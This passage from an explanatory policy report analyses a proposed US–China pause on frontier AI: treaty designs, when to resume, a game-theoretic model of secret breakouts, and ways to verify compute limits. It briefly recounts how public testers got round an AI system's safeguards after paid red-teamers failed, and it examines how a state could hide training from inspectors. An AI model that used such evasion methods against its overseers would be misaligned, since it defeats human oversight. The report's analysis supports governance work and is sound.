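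The authors chose this speed partly because they expect any agreement to fall apart eventually. They would rather use a decade or so of cooperation to solve the safety problem than wait 50 years and risk the agreement collapsing with little progress made. It is unclear whether the pause could last even until 2040.

Plan A would require rivals to share control over much more than AI companies. Astral Codex Ten considers a case in which AI makes the US economy grow by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, the US economy would have grown (2.5/2)¹⁰, or about nine, times larger relative to China's, and the United States could easily overpower China. To prevent this, the two governments would confine AI-driven growth to special zones that both can monitor. In practice, each would let its main rival help decide where and how its economy could grow, which is a much greater concession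 than letting inspectors count chips.

If the deal collapsed, both countries would resume racing, with much better models and many more chips than when they signed. Scher and colleagues list ways to undo these gains, though they left them out of their draft. Each country could install switches that let the other permanently disable its chips. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Or the two countries could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if either side left.

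These measures would suit Plan A's licensed data centres, but only if both governments installed them before relations broke down. Much of the economy might depend on AI by then, so a switch meant to enforce the deal would also let one country cripple the other. The switch would remove only hardware, so researchers who had learned to build a better model would still know how, and anyone with a hidden copy of the weights could run it on the remaining chips.

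### What critics said about Plan A

The main dispute in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement was about research. One commenter objected that limits on data centres would not stop somebody from discovering and publishing a learning method efficient enough to run a dangerous AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading their results. A reply called the objection overstated because Plan A already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. The authors were open to stricter rules if politicians would support them, but worried that limiting what researchers could say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe.

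Secrecy could also endanger the agreement. Another commenter asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials shared a breakthrough that nobody else knew about. Either government could use it in a hidden project that the other might never discover. Nobody in the discussion gave a convincing answer, and the commenter who wanted secrecy valued it mainly for the delay it would cause.

Other readers thought Plan A too fast. Some preferred a halt of more than 25 years, which the scenario includes as an alternative called Plan S. The scenario's writers conceded that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". One reader suggested restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years. Under Plan A, governments instead hold back algorithms, and progress comes mostly from additional compute.

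An important advantage of the reader's suggestion is that governments can count chips more easily than they can control ideas. Under Plan A, anyone who found a much better algorithm in the 2030s would also have far more chips to run it on. But Plan A's benefits, including medical advances and safety research, depend on its extra compute, and a government that agreed to fewer chips would have to do without many of them.

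### Acting without a treaty

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that the two countries can currently agree on meaningful binding limits. Under his approach, "AI safety in parallel", each government reduces the risks from its own AI because its national security requires it, whatever the other does.

Sheehan still wants the two countries to share ways of testing whether a model can design new pathogens or evade human control. They would do this in their official dialogue and in Track 2 meetings, where experts talk without representing their governments. Some of this knowledge would also help a rival build better AI, so he suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. A technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. He also thinks American officials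 could learn from China's system of compulsory registration and testing without copying its censorship.

Sheehan does not expect these talks to create trust, but he argues that specialists can often tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, which gives a government something better to rely on than its worst fears. He also thinks American officials should walk away if China offers stricter safety measures only in return for looser export controls on chips, because he thinks reluctant safety work would fail.

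Parallel action is hard to disrupt because neither country depends on the other keeping a promise. It could also partly meet Beijing's demand that Washington apply any rules to American companies first. But it doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma, since neither government has much reason to accept a long delay while its rival keeps developing AI. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach may not be enough as AI advances.

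IFP mainly wants a plan ready for its conditional form of pacing, and does not claim that the conditions for using it exist yet. For now, it wants policies that address serious and irreversible harm while barely slowing the use of existing AI. These policies should be worth having even if the danger turns out to be small, and should not penalise cautious companies or countries or create a regulator that is easy to misuse.

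Most of its 23 recommendations concern what the US government can see and do. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. The centre would write guidelines on how much risk is too much, how closely people should supervise automated research, and how companies could move staff and chips to other work in an emergency. IFP sees the main benefit as officials and companies having planned together, and does not ask anyone to promise to follow the guidelines. It also wants engineers to build a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully check, and intelligence agencies to watch Chinese AI companies more closely.

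Preparation of this kind would make the stricter designs possible. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology Plan A needs is one to two years away, so governments that wait for a crisis to start preparing may be unable to carry out a joint pause when they want one. However, some of the preparations could make China less willing to agree. IFP combines the verification work with tighter chip controls and more spying, which Beijing would probably see as further containment. A company may also find non-binding guidelines easy to ignore once it has a valuable model almost ready.

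### Deciding when it is safe to resume

Treaty negotiators would have to decide in advance what would allow development to resume. Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest several conditions, including a field of safety research with years of success, expert consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls against misuse.

Finke calls any condition for loosening the limits a relaxation condition, and any condition for ending the agreement for good a termination condition. None of the past treaties he surveyed has a test for deciding when its purpose has been achieved and it can end. They mainly set out how a country may leave before that purpose is achieved.

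Finke judges possible conditions for ending a pause by four criteria. A condition is accurate if it is met only when AI has become safe enough to develop, even though companies will try to satisfy its wording and others may try to prolong the pause. It is verifiable if everyone can tell whether it has been met. It preserves sovereignty if governments can still change course when their own view of the risk changes, and it has precedent if earlier treaties have used it successfully. He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

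No condition does well on all four criteria. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedent, but reaching it doesn't show whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is the most accurate condition he considers, but it is harder to verify and has little precedent. A period without serious AI accidents is easy to observe, but it is weak evidence about stronger models that nobody has been allowed to build, and someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause an accident on purpose.

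A council of safety experts could judge the evidence, but governments would have to agree on what to ask it. They might ask for the probability that unrestricted AI would cause human extinction over the next 25 years. But a government may disagree with the answer, or care more about unemployment than the council does, and it would then be letting outsiders decide a question of national policy. Finke instead proposes a list of specific technical problems, like the unsolved problems for which mathematicians can win prizes. The council would only have to decide whether somebody had solved them.

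Even a specific test can give false assurance. In an experiment Finke describes, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful material, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. After the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If passing the original test had been the condition for ending a pause, governments would have resumed development relying on a safeguard that was about to fail. Finke therefore considers none of his technical conditions sufficient on its own.

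He recommends starting the limits before anyone has settled the conditions. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments still couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

### How much notice should a country give?

Finke would let a country leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a third of what Scher and colleagues require. He imagines that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, has obtained enough chips to train a model at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest any company has built a frontier data centre is about four months. With four months' notice, members could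 resume development before that country caught up. Finke would shorten the notice period if construction became faster, and would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

Scher and colleagues chose a 12-month notice period because they worry more about the country that leaves, and want time to remove its chips. This seems the more serious problem between the United States and China. An American company with working data centres could resume training without building anything, so a four-month notice period would be all the warning China got. A government in a hurry could ignore a long notice period, but doing so would at least give the other members an early and unmistakable signal.

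### Why an end date can restart the race

An expiry date can undermine a pause while the pause is still in force. Finke points out that AI developers who expect an agreement to lapse can spend its final months preparing to speed up. Suppose a pause lasts 60 months and a data centre takes 12 months to build. A company that expects no renewal should start building by month 48, which is legal if the agreement limits only training runs. The rival government sees the construction, concludes that the other side doesn't intend to renew, and encourages its own companies to build. By month 60 both sides have large new data centres, and renewal looks far less attractive than it did a year earlier.

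Governments could ban the preparations too, but they would look much like construction for ordinary customers. Finke also expects companies and other groups to concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision, because everyone knows when it will take place.

The two proposals have different defaults if governments disagree. Finke's pause lapses unless they agree to extend it, so an impatient country that was ahead could refuse and wait for it to end. Scher and colleagues' treaty has no end date, and both the United States and China must agree to loosen it. The leader could not wait for it to expire, but the trailing country could hold the leader back indefinitely by refusing to loosen it, and a leader that foresaw this might never sign.

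Finke envisions raising the limit gradually, which would make the end of a pause less abrupt. If governments raised it from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP at once, a company that had stockpiled chips could immediately attempt a run 100 times larger. With four equal steps, each increase would allow a run only about three times larger than the last. Most of a large stockpile would be useless for frontier training at first, so companies would have less reason to build one. Researchers could also study the new models before each increase, and governments could stop if the results were bad.

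However, the schedule would have to account for improvements in algorithms. If governments tripled the limit every year while algorithms continued to improve at their past rate, the effective scale of training would grow about ninefold a year. Plan A avoids this problem by limiting capabilities instead of compute. But Finke notes that nobody has yet defined levels of capability in a way that developers couldn't get around, and developers may learn from a test that a model is too capable only after they have trained it.

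Gradual increases mainly weaken the motive to prepare for a scheduled restart. They do much less to reassure a government that fears its rival will quit without warning, and that government would still want a reserve of chips.

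## How long can a pause hold before a breakout pays?

A breakout is a secret or sudden return to AI development by a country that agreed to pause. Whether a breakout is worthwhile depends largely on the response window, the time the other country has to act before the breakout becomes decisive. Gan found that this window shrinks during a pause even if nobody cheats. In his main example, two countries plan a 36-month pause, but after 18.9 months the monitoring needed to protect it becomes a greater burden than the pause is worth to them.

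The example begins when the leading country has what AI Futures Project calls an Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. The group's median forecasts for when this AI will arrive range from 2027 to 2030. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. The follower is six months behind.

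### Why a six-month lead can last a year

If the leader stopped and the follower kept up its old speed, the lead would be gone in six months. But the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader, so it slows down as it catches up. Gan's equation for its progress is:

d*F*/d*t* = *a* · *e*ᵞᵗ · *φ* + *δG*

*F* is the follower's capability and *t* is time in months. The first term on the right is the follower's own research, which starts at speed *a* and gets faster as the country gets more chips (*e*ᵞᵗ) and as better models help with the research (*φ*). Quadrupling its compute doubles its research capacity. The second term is diffusion, the spread of know-how from the leader. *G* is the gap between the two countries, and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, 10.6% in the main example.

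A simplified version without chip growth shows why the follower slows down. Suppose the follower starts six months behind and at first makes one month's worth of progress each month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. Once it has closed half the gap, it has half as much left to learn from the leader, so diffusion adds only 0.4 a month, for a total of 0.6. Just before it catches up, the total is down to 0.2. The first half of the gap takes less than four months to close and the second half more than eight, so catching up takes about 12 months.

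In the full version, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan calculated this figure rather than measuring it. AI Futures Project judges that the US lead is four to eight months but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, and Gan worked out how much diffusion would make both estimates true. With the same 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply 94% and an eight-month lead 58%.

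The size of the lead is disputed. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that a US government testing centre placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier and thought the gap was widening, while independent measurements showed it roughly constant. The 12-month figure is harder to check because no leader has ever stopped development.

### Why the window shrinks when both sides comply

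During a joint pause, neither country's models improve, so the gap stays at six months, but both countries keep adding chips. With compute doubling every six months, the follower has four times its original research capacity after two years. A secret project launched then would start from the same model as one launched on the first day, but its own research would go much faster, so it would catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12.

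Suppose inspectors take ten months to discover a secret project. If the follower starts one on the first day of the pause, the inspectors discover it two months before the follower catches up. If the follower starts a year into the pause, it needs only 8.61 months to catch up, and the inspectors are too late. An inspection system that was good enough when the countries signed can therefore become inadequate even if it works as well as before and the visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same.

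### What monitoring has to achieve, and what it may cost

To work out when a country gains from a breakout, Gan gives each country 1 point for surviving and assigns another 4 points to strategic control of the world. The two countries split those 4 points equally unless one breaks out successfully and takes them all. He assumes a 10% risk of catastrophe if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. He subtracts 0.8 points for developing AI and 0.2 for waiting. A joint pause is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 points to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. A successful breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that attempts it and 0.6 to the other. Without monitoring, the countries are again in a prisoner's dilemma, and both race.

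Monitoring has to deter a breakout. If inspectors catch the cheating country in time, its rival restarts and the cheat gets only the 1.0 points of a race. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to lower the expected value of a breakout from 3.2 to 2.5, the same as honest cooperation. With a 12-month window, inspectors have that chance if they would take 31 months on average to discover a secret project. With a shorter window, they have to work faster to have the same chance.

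Monitoring also has to cost each country less than the 1.5 points it gains from a joint pause over a race. At Gan's assumed price, 1.5 points buys inspectors who would take 18 months on average to discover a secret project. To have a 32% chance of finding it in time, they need a window of at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The actual window shrinks to that length at month 18.9.

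| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Average time to discovery needed (months) | Value of the pause to each country after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.699 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but paying them would leave each country with less than the 1.0 points it would get from racing.

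Deterrence in this sense is weak protection. A country that broke out anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, and a government that thought its survival was at stake might well want better than a 32% chance that its rival's breakout would fail. Reducing the chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times what either country gains from the agreement.

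If both countries kept to it, a pause that lasted only until month 18.9 would bring most of the benefit of the planned 36 months. In Gan's simulations, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% with a 12-month joint pause, 7% with 24 months and 2.3% with 36. These figures apply only if the first country to finish developing advanced AI makes the world safe from the other's AI. If it doesn't, a 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79%.

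### What would lengthen or shorten the agreement

Gan changed the main example one assumption at a time:

| Change | Last month in which both countries would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause never starts |
| Both countries must do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
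| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |

Cheaper monitoring helps because the countries can afford faster inspectors, who need a window of only 3.45 months. The limit is 31.8 months because a breakout started after that could not succeed before the pause is due to end.

Matched safety research has a less direct effect. The follower would normally do less safety research than the leader, and requiring it to do as much cuts the simulated risk of a 36-month pause by 32%. Gan applied the same cut to the 10% risk he assumed for a joint pause. That raised the pause's value from 2.5 to 2.6 points, which made a breakout less tempting and left more to spend on monitoring. A window of 5.44 months was then enough. He acknowledges that this is an illustration of the effect's size, not an estimate. Still, the result gives negotiators a reason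 to include safety research in an agreement instead of leaving it to each country.

### Rivals with similar compute have less time

The follower in the main example depends heavily on the leader, doing only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. China probably has more compute than that. Parrack's estimate of a nine-to-one American advantage would give it 11% of the leader's compute, or about a third of the leader's research capacity. In Gan's nearest cases, the follower has 27% or 42% of the leader's research capacity, and the agreement lasts only 8.0 or 2.5 months, respectively.

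Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That corresponds to the 27% case, though one site is weak evidence of what a whole country could assemble. Chinese researchers might also get less out of each chip. Even so, 18.9 months looks optimistic for the United States and China.

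A follower with the same compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months without learning anything from the leader. It would repeat six months of the leader's work with more chips than the leader had at the time, and it wouldn't slow down as it got closer. Deterring this follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so no agreement could begin at the original price of monitoring. At half that price, an agreement could begin, but Gan's formula implies it would last only about five months.

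If the countries are also equal in capability, any secret progress immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. How long the agreement can last then depends on how big a lead is decisive. If a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress is decisive, no agreement can start. If the decisive lead is 12 months of such progress, the pause can last until month 12.4.

### How far to trust the 18.9 months

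Gan says the points he gives to survival and strategic control are not based on evidence, and he also chose the price of monitoring as an illustration. The date is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Several of its assumptions also favour an agreement more than they first appear to.

The most damaging test uses the risk of catastrophe from his own simulations, which is 80% in a race rather than the 40% assumed in the main example. At 80%, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather let it go ahead than join the race. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart wouldn't deter it, however closely it was monitored. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough for the threat to be believable. But by month 10.4 the shrinking window has made monitoring too expensive. The agreement would therefore work for only about four months, and the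 countries would have to get through the first six months without it.

In the model, a breakout also counts as decisive as soon as the follower overtakes the paused leader. But in one simulation, the leader is still first to build AI that beats top experts, even though the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. The leader has far more research capacity, and a follower that has moved ahead has nobody left to learn from. This follower's breakout would be decisive only if a temporary lead were useful even without finishing first, for example because the follower could use its better AI to attack before the leader recovered.

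The main example also treats the two countries differently. The window for catching a breakout by the *leader* stays at 12 months throughout, only because Gan set it there. If that window also shrinks as chips accumulate, and 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, the pause fails at month 12.4 instead of 18.9, and the follower would have more to fear than the leader.

The model assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, and its monitoring cost excludes the risk that they expose secrets. If that risk raised the cost by about three-quarters, the agreement could not begin. However, the model covers only one round of decisions. Governments that expected to renew the agreement many times would have more to lose by breaking it, which could make cooperation easier.

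### Limiting chips during a pause

The window shrinks because more chips become available to a secret project over time, regardless of these points or prices. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, or quadruples each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about that fast, while the world's total tripled in 2025. More recently, Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Gan's assumption therefore fits a leading company better than a whole country.

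If both countries stopped adding chips when the pause began, the response window would stop shrinking. Slower growth would also help. If compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six, a secret project would take nearly 38 months to reach the research capacity it has at month 18.9 in the main example, and the 36-month pause would be over by then.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes what could happen over a longer period without such a limit. Under Plan A, which holds back software while hardware grows, total compute would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the plan's own estimate, ten times the compute makes AI development about five times faster. Forethought therefore calculates that development would go 25 times as fast if it restarted in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it restarted in 2040. A year's progress could then take two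 weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. To guard against this, Plan A would let each country destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats. But a government that did so would be certain to lose its own data centres too, and Forethought doubts that it would go through with it.

Forethought leans towards banning new chips and chip factories at first, and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could allow more chips later, but it would be very difficult to persuade them to destroy chips they already had. However, better software is more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects. Extra compute also lets developers use large models whose reasoning people can read, which is probably safer than using equally capable smaller models whose reasoning people can't follow.

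The answer depends heavily on which chips a cheating country could use. In Gan's analysis, a secret project benefits from all the growth in the follower's compute, but inspectors might notice if it used chips in declared data centres. A defence of Plan A in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. If so, its progress would depend mainly on the chips its government had hidden, and new chips in declared data centres would help it little. Those new chips would matter far more in an open breakout, when the government no longer cared whether inspectors noticed.

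## Can compliance be checked when neither side trusts the other?

States that distrust each other can only partly check compliance. Inspectors could start counting the chips in declared data centres almost immediately. Confirming what those chips are running is harder, since engineers have tested the methods only on a small scale. Nobody has a reliable way to find a small hidden data centre, or a few people carrying on banned research.

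According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors have to check both that a country's declared computing is what the country claims and that it isn't doing more in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals and found that they focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding unknown ones.

| Check | Evidence | Who collects it | Main cost | What it could miss | Readiness |
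|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring and counting chips | Owners' records, visits, cameras | Foreign or joint inspectors | Staff and access to sites | Chips left off the list | Usable now |
| Tracing new chips | Factory output and deliveries | Inspectors at factories and data centres | Staff and manufacturers' cooperation | Older chips, thefts in transit | Feasible now, details unfinished |
| Confirming workloads | Electric current, network traffic, repeated calculations | Devices that both sides have examined | New equipment, some risk to secrets | Disguised training | Small prototypes |
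| Finding undeclared sites | Satellite images, power use, sales records, informants | Intelligence agencies | Intelligence staff and equipment | Small or well-hidden sites | In use, but weak for small sites |
| Checking research | Code, records, interviews, informants | Auditors and intelligence agencies | Privacy, delays to permitted research | Small or automated projects | Informants and interviews usable now, software checks not |

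### Declaring and counting chips

Each government would begin by giving the other a list of its AI chips and their locations. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A mainly covers specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100, so the list would not have to include every phone and laptop. Hundreds of ordinary chips are a poor substitute for one H100 because they have too little memory and lose time passing data to each other. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that better methods of training over slow connections could weaken this distinction, so governments would have to keep updating which types of chip are covered.

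Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say this could start immediately if governments allowed access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Counting can confirm that every chip on the list is where it should be, but not that the list is complete.

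Future chips could reveal their location by answering signals from servers around the world. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This would show roughly where the chip was without a foreign inspector entering the building. However, each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart therefore think this method needs more secure chips, or a second processor attached to each existing chip.

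### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, that three companies make the fast memory AI chips need, and that only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, governments could stop production there.

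Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, although a smuggler might still steal chips in transit. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible for now because it would be too large and complex. But they don't address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. China would have to trust tracking at factories in Taiwan and other places close to its rival, and the United States would want inspectors inside China's chip factories.

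Factory tracking also misses chips sold before the agreement. A chip that a government hid on the first day could stay hidden for years, so the initial count is very important.

### Working out what the chips are doing

The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one (inference). A pause would usually forbid large training runs but allow inference, so inspectors would have to be able to tell the two apart.

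Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check compliance. Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do, devices on the network cables could copy the data passing between chips, or sensors outside the chips could measure signals such as power use. The security features would reveal the most, but a government may not trust chips from its rival's suppliers. The other two methods could work with existing chips.

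Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a sensor of this kind on a single Nvidia H200. A probe clamped to the chip's power supply recorded 23.4 hours of electric current while the chip was idle, running a model or training one. Kimpson then fitted a detector to recordings of the permitted work alone, so that it would flag anything that looked different. Inspectors using this approach don't have to predict every way somebody might disguise training.

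The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, half of them within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That rate is impressively low for one chip, but if each chip in a 10,000-chip data centre had its own detector with the same error rate, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would need a way to combine the readings, and Kimpson did not test a probe on several chips at once.

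The detector also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm sounded almost constantly while the chip was idle, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. When the recording secretly included training, the detector could miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording and later test the detector with training they arrange themselves, though a poorly chosen test can also miss the fault. Recordings also may not stay accurate for long. In a smaller experiment, a detector that relied on a recording from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

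In two earlier experiments in 2026, software learned from labelled examples to recognise AI training. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp's software identified training with 97% accuracy in types of model it had not seen before, and that Rahman and Tajdari's reached 98% across nine types of chip. Both did worse when the training was disguised in certain ways. In the worst case, Rahman and Tajdari's software detected only 43% of the disguised training, while Gargiulo and Kulp recovered to at least 98% by adding a second test.

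These results make it likely that training has a recognisable electrical pattern, but they don't show that inspectors could catch a government that had studied their detector and adapted to it. Kimpson's model was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters, and frontier training uses thousands of chips together. An alarm shows only that the chip did something its owner had not declared, which might be an innocent mistake, so it doesn't prove that anyone broke an agreement.

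Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two larger trials that are under way. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that records the network traffic of a rack of H200s and repeats some of the calculations. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted sensors to racks of H100s, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat the sensors. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, which should make the results more credible than a developer's own claims. Amodo's account does not include any results yet.

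### Proving a limit without revealing secrets

A government might accept a limit on training but refuse to show its rival the model's weights, the training data or the code. Suppose that China has to prove that a data centre has not carried out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The check could work in four steps:

1. The operator declares every job and keeps a private record of it.
2. Devices on the network cables store a fingerprint of the data that passes through. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data. It changes if anyone alters the data, but nobody can work out the data from it.
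3. Inspectors later choose some of the jobs at random. The operator repeats them on a separate, secure computer, and the inspectors check that the fingerprints match.
4. The inspectors add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic in and out of a data centre so that inspectors can check whether the operator has declared its work honestly. If the operator had lied about 1% of its jobs, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false declaration. Inspectors would still need another way to decide whether the declared work was allowed.

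The fourth step is demanding. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s running efficiently could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If inspectors could account for 99% of them, the other 1% would be 2.6 × 10²³ operations, about a quarter of the limit. But an operator that saved its progress each month could use that 1% to complete a forbidden run in just under four months. Inspectors might prevent this by regularly erasing the chips' memory, so that no partly trained model remained. Amodo is working on that too, but according to one outside reading of an early test, erasing a single rack took about a day and left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

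The secure computer in the third step is another problem, because it could leak the operator's secrets if it belongs to the inspectors and give false answers if it belongs to the operator. Scher and Thiergart want a small data centre that both governments trust, but they call this "a tall order". A sealed processor attached to each chip could do some of the same work and destroy the chip if anybody tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

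Another, simpler proposal is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a very slow link to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, since text can pass through a slow link. But the groups could not easily train a big model together, because the updates that chips exchange during training are too large to send efficiently over such a link. Inspectors would need to examine the cables but not any code. But researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, and each improvement would force inspectors to make the links slower.

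Military work is even harder to check. An army might allow a sensor on its power supply but refuse to say what its chips were doing. Kimpson's method would then fail, because inspectors couldn't be sure that the original recording contained no training. Slow connections between chips would probably suit military sites better, since they limit what the chips can do together without revealing the work itself, though nobody has shown that this would satisfy two rival armies.

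### Looking for undeclared sites

Governments would search for hidden data centres mainly with their own satellites and intelligence agencies, known in arms control as national technical means. Satellites can identify a large data centre by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this works reliably above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s. In the analysis they rely on, software found every data centre above that size in satellite images and missed all four smaller ones.

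A data centre with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment that looks like the equipment at many hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 H100s could fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Electricity records don't reliably identify small data centres either, because many ordinary businesses use as much power. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government's rivals can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

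Satellites can reliably find only sites at least about 600 times the size of the 16-H100 limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. To enforce that limit, governments would depend on sales records, informants, spies and inspections, all of which work less well at sites with few staff and suppliers.

### Is 99% of compute easy to declare?

Defenders of Plan A argue that verification is feasible because about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Public evidence neither confirms nor refutes this. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's data cover 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house 15% of them, though it looked only for the largest sites, and has traced 15.7 million (78%) to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving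 about a million chips (5%) unaccounted for. Those chips might all be in large data centres, but the public data don't show whether they are, and intelligence agencies may know more.

The claim is also about what governments *could* declare, and a government planning to cheat would leave some chips out. Plan A estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could probably obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. A hidden share of 1% falls within that range.

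One per cent of the world's chips would be about 202,000. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million chips to China, so if China held all the missing chips, they would equal 18% of its known stock. Suppose instead that China hid only 1% of that stock, or 11,200 chips. If each one matched an H100 running efficiently, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the time for a training run would be:

time = operations needed ÷ (11,200 × 10¹⁵ operations per second)

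The last column below shows the figures if the chips work at a third of that speed, either because they are weaker or because slow connections limit them.

| Size of the training run | Time at full speed | Time at one-third speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow | 1 day | 3 days |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's | 0.7 months | 2.1 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.4 months | 10 months |
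| 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in two other proposals | 34 months | 102 months |

A gap of 1% is far too large for the strictest treaty, because China could complete a banned run over a weekend, well before inspectors were likely to notice. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same chips would need almost three years, which gives spies and informants a real chance to detect it. But this looser limit would also let both countries openly train much stronger models.

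The table leaves out some difficulties a cheat would face. Developers run many experiments before a final training run, and those experiments need chips too. In one building, 11,200 H100s would use about 11 megawatts, just enough to be detectable by satellite. Spreading them over many small sites would make them harder to detect but probably also slow the training.

Better algorithms would make cheating easier. If the compute needed for a given level of capability kept falling by two-thirds a year, after three years the hidden chips could match the result of today's 10²⁶ FLOP run in less than four days instead of 3.4 months. Governments could lower the limit, but would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail before factory tracking or the monitoring of known sites did. Inspectors would therefore have to enforce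 the treaty's research ban as well.

### Checking that banned research has stopped

Research is the hardest thing to check because it can require so little computing hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

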